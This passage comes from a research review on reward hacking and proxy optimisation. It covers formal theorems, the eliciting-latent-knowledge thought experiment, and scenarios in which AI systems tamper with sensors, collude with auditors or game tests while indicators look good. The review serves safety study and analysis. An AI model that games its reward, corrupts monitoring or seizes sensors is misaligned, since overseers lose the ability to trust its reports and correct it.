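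Bertran and colleagues could recognise those checkpoints by asking a fresh agent to reproduce the result from the training data and a description of at most 128 tokens. That is enough room to describe a good training method but not to list thousands of memorised answers. The test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. It requires another training run each time, which is a serious drawback when a run takes weeks. It also misses any trick that is easy to describe. For example, an agent told to write longer answers with more citations could easily reproduce the legal model's high reward.

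The leaderboard in the Nemotron competition could also become less reliable with repeated use. Shi and colleagues call their 0.86 a held-out score, but the system had read the leaderboard after every round and changed its policy accordingly. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent must not use the held-out test to guide its search at all. Four rounds probably revealed little, but the system's rank of 8th among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June still came from the public leaderboard. NVIDIA kept a private leaderboard for the final scores, and one team that came second in public finished sixth there. Keeping a separate final test requires enough examples for both tests. *MAGNET* (2026), which describes another automated research loop, acknowledges that this may be impossible with small private datasets and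 advises developers to report the risk of overfitting instead.

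## What has been proved about optimising a proxy

For each failure described so far, someone could argue that a better proxy would have prevented it. Theorems can test that argument because a theorem covers every proxy of a given kind. Each theorem rests on assumptions, and much of the disagreement about these results is over whether real systems meet them.

### Leaving out something that matters

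In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study proxies that omit part of the goal. In their model, the state of the world is a list of features, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so eventually one feature can rise only if another falls. Every feature also has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends only on the features it includes and rises with each of them, and an AI system raises it as far as resources allow.

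Suppose that two features, x and y, share ten units of some resource, so that x + y = 10. People value both, with diminishing returns:

U = ln x + ln y

The proxy is ln x alone.

| x | y | Proxy (ln x) | Goal (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |

The proxy and the goal rise together until the resource is evenly split. After that, each unit moved to x adds less to ln x than it takes from ln y, so the goal falls. The proxy column doesn't show where this change happens. The last step in the table adds only 0.1 to the proxy and lowers the goal by 2.2.

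Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles in some state, every feature the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the system could reduce an omitted feature a little further and use the freed resources to increase an included one, which would raise the proxy.

That need not be a disaster, so the main theorem adds a condition. For any level u, the feasible states in which the goal's value is at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the goal's value below u, whatever u is, provided an omitted feature can fall low enough.

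To see why, take u = 2 in the example. Among the feasible states where the goal's value is at least 2, the one with the highest proxy score has x at about 9.2. Moving slightly more of the resource to x raises the proxy score further, so the proxy's maximum must lie outside this set, where the goal's value is less than 2. The same argument works for any other u.

In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth raises two objections. First, the loss depends on how far the omitted feature can fall. If y cannot go below 3, the system stops at (7, 3), where U is 3.04, which is below the best possible 3.22 but above the starting value of 2.77. Second, the theorem's condition excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. If U were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states, the system would behave the same way, but the theorem would no longer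 apply.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", the best feasible states all have some omitted feature above its minimum, so optimising the proxy cannot lead to any of them. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Starting from (2, 8), both conditions hold if the minimum of y is 1, but only Minimal Balance holds if it is 3. Neither condition indicates how soon the harm arrives.

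A proxy that includes every feature can still fail by weighting them wrongly. An efficient compromise is a state in which no feature can rise unless another falls. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every such compromise, however bad, optimising some proxy that rises with every feature leads to it. In the example, the proxy ln x + 0.01 ln y includes both features, but its maximum is at about (9.90, 0.10), where U is −0.02.

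Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some repairs work. If the system leaves the omitted features as they are, a suitable proxy rises only when the goal does. From (2, 8) this would block all progress, because x can grow only if y shrinks. Alternatively, people can keep changing the proxy to cover whichever features currently add most to the goal per unit of resource. At (2, 8) an extra unit is worth about 1/2 in x and 1/8 in y, so the system should pursue x. At (5, 5) the two are worth the same, so it should stop. This guarantee requires a system that wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to update the proxy in time. Neth points out that it also requires people to measure every feature and how much it matters, and people who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

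### How close a proxy has to be

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy could never mislead. They call a proxy and a goal hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

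That safety disappears if the robot can clean each room with any probability. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans any other room. It scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the goal. Another policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. It scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the goal, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless the directions for proxy and goal coincide, some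 small change of policy raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. The result still holds when the choice is limited to policies that score well on the proxy.

With a finite list of policies, a useful and safe proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this part of the result by adding an exception for policies whose frequencies all lie on a single line. It also proves a similar impossibility for agents that plan inside an imperfect simulation. For these agents, even a finite list of policies may offer no safe option, although planning over a short enough horizon keeps the error small.

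Under the hackability test, a proxy counts as unsafe if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the loss is tiny and training would never move from one policy to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the resulting definition clearly too restrictive.

A proxy with a single error can still lead to a bad outcome if the error puts a bad option at the top of the ranking. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. The operators value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A proxy could match the first three values but give the collision 1.0. An agent that maximises this proxy will crash the trains, even though the proxy is right about three of the four settings.

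A railway with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings. A proxy could be right about all but one of them and still lead an agent to choose the worst one. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a proxy this bad exists whenever the permitted error rate allows one mistake. If people consider many states perfect, the proxy must be wrong about all of those too, so a low enough error rate rules out this outcome. In a continuous world, any error rate above zero allows it, because the proxy can have an arbitrarily thin spike at the worst point.

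These proofs show that such proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues concede that the spiked proxy is not very natural, and they suggest limiting optimisation, for example with a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top slice of options instead of taking the best. On the railway with 20 switches, the top 1% contains about 10,500 settings. A quantiliser would choose the collision about once in 10,500 tries, while a maximiser would choose it every time. If the proxy is right about all the other settings, the rest of that slice is among the best 1%, so the quantiliser loses little.

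### Knowing when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why performance on the goal often rises before it falls when a policy is trained on a proxy. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, and the frequencies that policies can achieve fill a convex shape with flat sides. The paper models training as a path through this shape that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible. When the path meets a side, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction can reduce performance on the goal.

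The shape is like a field with straight fences. The proxy rises fastest due north, and the goal rises fastest 40° east of north. Someone walking north gains 1 on the proxy and 0.77 on the goal per metre, until they meet a fence that runs 60° west of north. Following the fence still adds 0.5 to the proxy per metre, but it lowers the goal by 0.17 because the path is now 100° away from the goal's direction. The proxy and the goal still rise fastest in the same directions as before, but the fence limits where the walker can go.

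This leads to a rule for stopping early. If a developer knows that the goal's direction is within some angle θ of the proxy's, the goal is certain to keep rising as long as the path stays within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction. For θ = 40°, the developer should stop once the path has turned more than 50° from the proxy's direction. Some of these stops are unnecessary. If the fence had run 60° east of north, the rule would have called for a stop, even though the path would have been only 20° from the goal's direction and continuing would have raised the goal. The rule also requires a value for θ, which the developer cannot get from the proxy.

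Laidlaw and colleagues start from a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before further training. They call something a proxy only if it is correlated with the goal under that policy. They define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that produces a policy that does worse on the goal than the reference policy.

Correlation does give some protection, provided that the new policy stays close to the reference. Let r be the correlation and a the gain in the proxy, and measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

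gain in goal ≥ r·a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²)

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the policy has moved. It takes the relative change in each output's probability, squares it and averages over the reference policy's outputs. An output that becomes twice as likely has a squared change of 1, and one that becomes ten times as likely has a squared change of 81.

The formula comes from splitting the goal into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The first part rises by r·a. The remainder could fall, but the size of the change in policy limits how far.

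Suppose r is 0.8 and proxy scores follow a bell curve. If a developer keeps only the top-scoring half of outputs, a is 0.80 and χ² is 1, so the goal rises by at least 0.28. If the developer keeps only the top tenth, a is 1.75 and χ² is 9, and the guaranteed minimum drops to −0.06. The goal would probably still rise, but a correlation of 0.8 no longer guarantees it. A correlation of 0.95 would guarantee a gain of about 0.9 for the top tenth. To estimate r, a developer has to measure the goal on a sample of the reference policy's outputs.

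### Rare, enormous errors

Developers usually limit the KL distance rather than χ², but a small KL distance does not give the same protection. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) identifies conditions under which optimisation fails despite a KL penalty because the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with size.

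Suppose that a reward model overrates one response in t² by more than t points, for every t above 1. One response in a million is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. Suppose also that these errors are independent of a response's quality. A policy can replace a small share of its responses with overrated ones and leave the rest unchanged.

| Size of error | Original share of responses | New share | KL distance (nats) | χ² | Rise in average score, at least |
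|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 thousand | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 100 | 10 |
| Over 1 million | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 10⁶ | 1,000 |
| Over 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003 | 10¹⁰ | 100,000 |

The score grows without limit while the KL distance shrinks towards zero, so no fixed penalty on that distance can prevent this growth. Making a response more likely adds to the distance only with the logarithm of how rare the response was, whereas the gain in score is proportional to the size of the error. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, responses overrated by t have a share of roughly e^(−t²/2), so the penalty for reaching them grows with t² and soon outweighs the gain.

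In every row, at least 99% of responses are the same as before, so performance on the goal hardly changes. The score becomes astronomical without any improvement, but the outcome is not disastrous. Capping the reward model's scores would prevent this, as would penalising χ², which grows quickly down the table.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) compare the tails of the error and the goal more generally. They look at only the candidates with the highest proxy scores, make that group ever smaller, and ask what happens to the correlation between proxy and goal within it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise their three cases:

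- **Benign.** The goal has the heavier tail, and optimisation remains useful. If errors never exceed 10 points but quality has no limit, a score of 1,000 means a quality of at least 990.
- **Weak.** The error has a heavier tail, and the correlation fades to zero. If quality never exceeds 10 points and errors have no limit, a score of 1,000 is almost all error, and higher scores bring nothing.
- **Strong.** The correlation turns negative, and further optimisation does harm. This can happen if whatever inflates the score also causes damage. An error of 2,000 and a quality of −1,000 together give a score of 1,000.

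The proofs cover particular families of distributions, so the general pattern is still a well-supported guess. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot know which case they are in, because nobody can write the goal down exactly and so nobody can work out the tail of the error. They conclude that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

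Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the strong case is common. Testing gives limited reassurance. If 3,000 randomly chosen outputs contain no enormous error, such errors could still make up to 0.1% of all outputs, at 95% confidence, and strong optimisation would find any that exist.

### Very capable agents with a fixed objective

The results so far concern how well a proxy matches the goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask instead how much information about the goal a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. In their model, a designer fixes a reward for outcomes before knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward.

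They define catastrophe using two reference points. The first is the value of the best policy anyone could choose without knowing anything about the world or the goal. A robot with random controls, for instance, will probably fall over. The second is the value that results when a supremely capable agent maximises an arbitrary reward, which could mean rearranging the world into something unrecognisable. They expect the second value to be far lower than the first. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V set between the two.

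To stay above the threshold, the reward must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the goal. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could produce any one particular outcome, averaged over the designer's uncertainty about the world. D is the KL distance, in bits, between two biased coins. One lands heads with probability V. The other does so with probability v, which is the value from maximising an arbitrary reward plus half its standard deviation.

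In a simplified version of the proof, outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and only one group is attainable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest reward in that group. The designer does not know which group is attainable, so the reward must rank a safe outcome highest in most of them. Each group requires about D bits, and knowing the safe outcomes in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the bits required for each group are added together.

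With V = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of information about human preferences, but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent, where specifying one complete outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes. Whether the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

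The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, because somebody who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others, and a reward model can learn that from a few examples. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, but the groups must still be independent of one another. They argue that the requirement would still be large, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

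They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Some reward, at some level of optimisation pressure, will do better than the best uninformed policy, however little information the designer can provide, as long as some of the best uninformed policies might turn out to be better than others. Weak pressure shifts behaviour slightly towards higher reward. If the reward is even slightly positively correlated with the goal, the first small shift is an improvement on average, and serious damage takes a larger one. This matches the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models, but the theorem cannot be used to work out how much pressure is safe.

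Marklund and colleagues have since found a problem with their lower reference point. It depends on what an agent with an arbitrary reward would do, which is not obvious. Their paper *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) replaces both points. The upper one is now the value if nobody deploys the agent, and the lower one is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance is, say, 50% catastrophic if it loses at least half of the difference between the two values. In the paper's example, a small grid world, the values are 7.8 and 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is 50% catastrophic.

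The new definition provides a scale. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only compares a policy with one reference policy, so a policy that does slightly worse than the reference and one that performs catastrophically both count as hacking. But the new definition does not establish when catastrophic performance will occur, and the March theorem relies on the old definition.

### Two worlds with the same readings

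The conditions that make a proxy safe, such as a small angle, a high correlation or a thin tail of errors, describe how the proxy relates to the goal, so a developer who has only proxy data cannot check them. To prove this, it is enough to describe two worlds that produce the same proxy data but differ in how the proxy relates to the goal.

In both worlds, a school uses the tutoring program from the start of this report and records the average mark each term. In world A, the children's reading improves, though more slowly than their marks. In world B, the program soon switches to answer-elimination drills, and the children's reading gets worse.

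| Term | Average mark, both worlds | Reading ability, world A | Reading ability, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 66 | 62 |
| 3 | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| 4 | 90 | 78 | 54 |

Suppose everything else the dashboard records, such as minutes of practice and each child's individual answers, is also the same in both worlds. Any calculation on these records then gives the same output in both, so if it raises an alarm in world B, it raises a false alarm in world A. A calculation that involves chance has the same probability of raising an alarm in both worlds, so if it detects 90% of failures like world B, it also raises an alarm in 90% of successes like world A.

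Better software, a longer record of the same kind or a more careful statistician would not help. The statistician would hold exactly the same opinion about A and B after seeing the data as before.

Everitt and colleagues (2017) studied an agent whose reward signal may be corrupted in some situations. Skalse and colleagues describe the corrupted and true rewards in that model as exactly analogous to a proxy and a goal. According to Cross and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues showed that the agent cannot learn the true reward. This can happen because, as in the two-world argument, the agent can receive the same high signal from a good situation as from a bad one where the signal is corrupted.

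The argument works only if both worlds are possible, so an assumption that excludes one of them makes detection possible again. Suppose the school knows that marks never differ from reading ability by more than 12 points. World B exceeds this limit in term 3, so the school can rule it out. Marks have risen by 30 points since term 1, and the difference between marks and ability can account for at most 24 of those points, 12 in each term, so reading must have improved by at least 6.

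Some failures can be detected from the records alone, because a successful system could not have produced those records. For example, if a model gives conflicting answers to a question with only one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. The legal model that stopped answering is another example, since it could not have been answering correctly.

Another option is to collect several reports and limit how many can be corrupted. If five people independently assess a child, at most two are unreliable, and the reliable ones make no mistakes, then any result that at least three agree on is correct. With three unreliable assessors, the majority could be wrong. Adding assessors helps only if most are reliable, and reports that share a source of error should count as one.

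The most direct solution is to measure the goal, though finding a divergence early takes more data than finding it late. Suppose that reading ability varies between children with a standard deviation of 15 points. In term 4 the two worlds differ by 24 points, and a visitor who tests 20 randomly chosen children can easily tell the worlds apart, since the average of such a sample is typically off by only about 3 points. In term 2 the difference is 4 points, and the visitor would need to test about 87 children to have an 80% chance of detecting world B with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

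Neth discusses a less demanding approach, in which people do not need to measure the goal precisely. They judge only whether things are getting better or worse, and stop optimising when they get worse. However, the effects of optimising may be delayed, and something else may be causing the change. A good new teacher could hide the damage done by the drills, and a flu epidemic could make a useful program look harmful.

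The sample also has to come from the system's behaviour after optimisation. On the railway with 20 switches, an inspector who checked 1,000 random settings would have a 99.9% chance of missing the collision. The inspector would find it by checking the one setting that the agent chose, and has to do so before the trains run.

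## Scenarios in which every indicator looks good and the world does not

In all the cases so far, somebody eventually discovered the problem. Researchers compared the hospital's risk score with blood tests, and maintainers read the coding agents' changes. Some writers on AI safety argue that people could lose the ability to discover such problems once AI systems carry out plans that nobody can understand. They argue mostly through thought experiments and stories about the future, which can show how such a failure might happen but not how likely it is.

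### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The diamond's owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so the AI does that. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and a model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI then carries out the actions whose predicted footage it expects people to rate highest.

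Some of the possible sequences of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good as if the diamond were safe. More cameras would make this harder, and Christiano and colleagues think it wise to install them. But a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, so the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

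This resembles the two schools with identical records, where no calculation could tell real progress from false. But the vault's owner has one extra source of information, the predictor itself. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after someone has tampered with it, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The owner needs a way to extract that information.

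The obvious method is to train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can answer reliably only about situations they understand, so they train the reporter on those, including cases of clumsy tampering by a weaker AI, and hope it also answers honestly about harder ones.

Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal picture of the room into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports it. A *human simulator* uses only the footage and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

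| Situation | Diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Theft in full view of the camera | No | "No" | "No" |
| Clumsy tampering that people can spot | No | "No" | "No" |
| Tampering that people cannot spot | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where people would give the wrong answer. If people also make mistakes on the training questions, the human simulator scores higher in training because it copies those mistakes. If they make none, the two reporters score the same.

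Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. That uncertainty is enough for them to reject the method, because they want one that works even in the worst case. Most developers would settle for a method that usually works, and the thought experiment leaves open their main question, which is whether this one does.

The closest observed case is the experiment in which training models on hurried evaluators' approval made their wrong answers more convincing. The experiment did not show that the models represented the correct answers internally.

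### Attempts to break the tie

Nobody has solved the diamond problem, and a proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. The paper calls an answer honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. It shows that in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable and informed agent is honest exactly when its answers are true. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty.

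If the evaluator's training feedback contains mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator. If the feedback is perfect during training but the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if all the labels are right, the model could have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's opinion, and these differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

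The proof covers training methods that depend only on behaviour and treat agents that perform equally well the same. It might not apply to a method that uses evidence from inside the model. The researchers suggest using such evidence as feedback but offer no solution.

Others have looked for ways to favour the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a hacked camera hides its theft. The simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ. This reward alone cannot guarantee that those answers are true. ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to separate predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which someone tampers with the cameras.

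*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asking it to behave as if the overseer were ideal. Earlier research offers some hope, since it found that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. But nobody can supply examples of ideal oversight for questions that no person can judge, so the method depends on the model extrapolating in the right direction.

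### Getting what we measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had already described how a whole society might end up in the diamond owner's position. It begins by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether he should. A campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide, because no one can quickly observe whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants.

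Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to favour goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can reduce complaints by preventing crime or by suppressing the complaints. Advisers can help an investor change the world or persuade the investor that it has changed. Honest methods may work well for years, but continued trial and error will also find dishonest ones.

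People will recognise some of these failures and improve the indicators. Eventually, Christiano argues, the repairs will become too complicated for human reasoning, and people will hand them to machines that learn by trial and error on another measurable target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because many people really will be getting richer and appearing prosperous is one of the targets. A country that slows down could also fall behind economically and militarily.

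The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence. Such systems would also score well in training, because a good score is a way to gain influence, so no one could use the score to tell them apart from systems that simply do their job.

### How the story might unfold

In 2021, Christiano published a more detailed story, which he did not present as his main forecast. Compared with what he expected, making AI systems do what people want is harder in this story, society copes more competently, and the outcome is worse. He guessed that the story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these three dimensions.

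At first, AI systems run factories, write code, choose investments and design drones, and people can see why this is useful. Then the work becomes too complicated for anyone to say why one factory design is better than another, so people judge the systems by results, such as whether the products sell and whether their investments grow.

Some good results turn out to be false. An AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent quarterly results when it had no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it. People fix these problems by penalising the adviser when the fraud comes to light, replacing the bad audit figures with corrected ones, and checking the city by satellite. The systems then learn to avoid anything that people would later discover.

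In one scenario, people keep strengthening the checks, adding auditors for the auditors and hundreds of cameras in case any one fails. The automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and machines also build and maintain the sensors. Someone who takes a factory apart can't tell whether it makes consumer goods or weapons without asking another AI. Some AI auditors never find a problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report one but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand. Eventually the machines take control of the sensors and the training data, and the reports stay perfect while people lose power or die.

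| Step | Counterpart so far |
|---|---|
| AI does useful work, and people judge it by results | Observed in coding agents, feeds and chatbots |
| An indicator fails and people repair it | Observed, for example in the rollback of GPT-4o and METR's repaired test tasks |
| AI systems produce and check the indicators | Partly observed in reward models and automated judges, but people can still check samples |
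| People can no longer understand the repairs | Conjecture |
| No evidence independent of the machines remains | Conjecture |
| Machines seize the sensors | Conjecture |

The observed steps would also occur in a future that goes well, so they are weak evidence that the later steps will follow. The danger depends heavily on how much time people have to find better checks. Christiano centred the story on about three years of rapid change, guessed that the real transition would take between three and thirty years, and thought a slower one would be much less dangerous.

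### An economy that no longer needs people

Human influence could also fade without any AI system deceiving anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Economic growth is a decent proxy for human welfare in part because the people who produce things also buy them.

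If AI replaces most labour, that tie weakens. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, of which workers receive 60. If output doubles and labour's share falls to 40%, workers receive 80, which makes them richer but gives them less say over what the economy produces. If labour's share falls to 20%, they receive 40, a third less than before, although output growth is the same in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues call the first outcome relative disempowerment and the second absolute disempowerment. They acknowledge that capital income or government payments could make up the loss.

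Government payments create another difficulty. A state that taxes its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, but it has less reason to listen to them if it lives on taxes from AI companies and distributes the proceeds. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue have similarly tended to depend less on their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues would like to measure the change as it happens, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They admit that many social systems have no outside reference point for judging how well those systems serve people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism matters because the argument depends on machines replacing people in nearly every role. If progress stopped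 before then, employers and governments would still need human work, and people would keep some of the influence that comes with it.

### What people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) explain in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* why unchecked work might spread even if everyone knows the risk. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and expertise. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the Measurability Gap.

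Consider an agent that drafts contracts for £1 each. A lawyer charges £300 to check one and finds every error. One draft in fifty contains an error that causes £20,000 of damage, so an unchecked contract causes £400 of damage on average, and checking is worthwhile. But if the firm pays only half of the damage, with its customers bearing the rest, skipping the check costs it just £200 per contract. The firm saves £100 and its output looks the same, while the damage appears later and partly in other people's accounts. (The figures are invented.)

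Catalini and colleagues expect this to get worse as the supply of experts shrinks. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, but automation removes their jobs. Senior staff also record their expertise as training data for the systems that will replace them. The economists call the possible result a "Hollow Economy", in which output grows rapidly while human control declines.

The economy-wide decline remains a prediction, but parts of this scenario already have real counterparts, such as the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests but not the maintainers' review. The gap between indicator and purpose may be wider outside programming. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe software as something of an exception because programs can check its outputs and errors surface quickly. Legal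 work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it, and long-range plans often have no correct answer to compare with.

Niu (*The Chancellor Trap*, 2026) looked for signs that well-run institutions hide failures. Between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in their AI industries. Officials in those countries may be dealing with failures internally, where voters never see them. But capable governments may also have fewer failures, and either explanation would produce the same records. Niu calls the analysis a plausibility probe.

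### Would people notice?

Most people learn about the world from official figures, but also from going hungry, losing money and talking to their neighbours. When the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan his own diet, the first result included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he changed the program. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days. Perhaps people will discard bad indicators in future too, as they usually have with earlier technologies.

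The hospital risk score shows the limits of this. The evidence was in the records, but no single patient or doctor could see the pattern. People notice sudden, shared harms much more easily than harms that are spread out or delayed. Kulveit and colleagues add that noticing may not be enough. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to act together.

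Christiano accepts part of the objection. In the comments on his 2019 essay, he told Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, that most plausible ways of corrupting sensors would pass through stages that left hints. A weaker AI could recognise the hints and ensure such behaviour earned a low reward. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late, and thought people would typically solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

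Shulman doubted that the halfway state could last. If people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to build better AI and to undo damage such as that from feeds optimized for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would eventually lose nearly all control.

### Competition, liability and cheaper checking

Companies that deceive themselves ought to lose to companies that don't. In the discussion under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues that a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. He sees more danger where success depends on pleasing someone, such as a politician, who looks only at simple metrics. Christiano replies that long-term profit and survival are also easy to measure, so firms can pursue them without pursuing what people want.

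Both points seem right, but they apply to different errors. Competition punishes a firm for misjudging its own prospects. It does much less about harm to others, such as the unwelcome political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed.

Liability can fill some of that gap, and Catalini and colleagues recommend it. In the contract example, a firm that had to pay for all the damage would lose £400 by skipping a £300 check, so it would hire the lawyer. But the injured party has to discover the harm and show who caused it. Liability therefore works better for failures like a bad contract than for a slow loss of influence that has no single cause.

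AI could also make the checks cheaper. If a lawyer with AI tools could check a contract equally well for £100, even the firm that pays only half the damage would buy the check. Replacing the lawyer altogether is risky. Suppose the fully liable firm buys a £5 AI check, believing that it catches 90% of errors and leaves only £40 of expected damage. If the checker misses the same kinds of errors as the drafting agent and catches only 10%, the expected damage is £360, and dropping the £300 lawyer was a mistake. Catalini and colleagues warn of this false confidence. A firm can test for it by having a lawyer recheck a random sample, as long as lawyers can still recognise the errors.

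Ngo also questions whether capable systems would stick to measurable goals at all. Developers will probably train them on short tasks and rely on them to apply what they learn to long ones. People given instructions in an unfamiliar field can pick up its subtler aims, and AI systems might do the same. Christiano agrees that this could solve the problem, but he considers it an open question whether a system that extends its skills from short tasks to long ones will also extend its aims from what people can measure to what they want. The same question arises about honesty in the diamond puzzle.

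### Narrower tasks and better metrics

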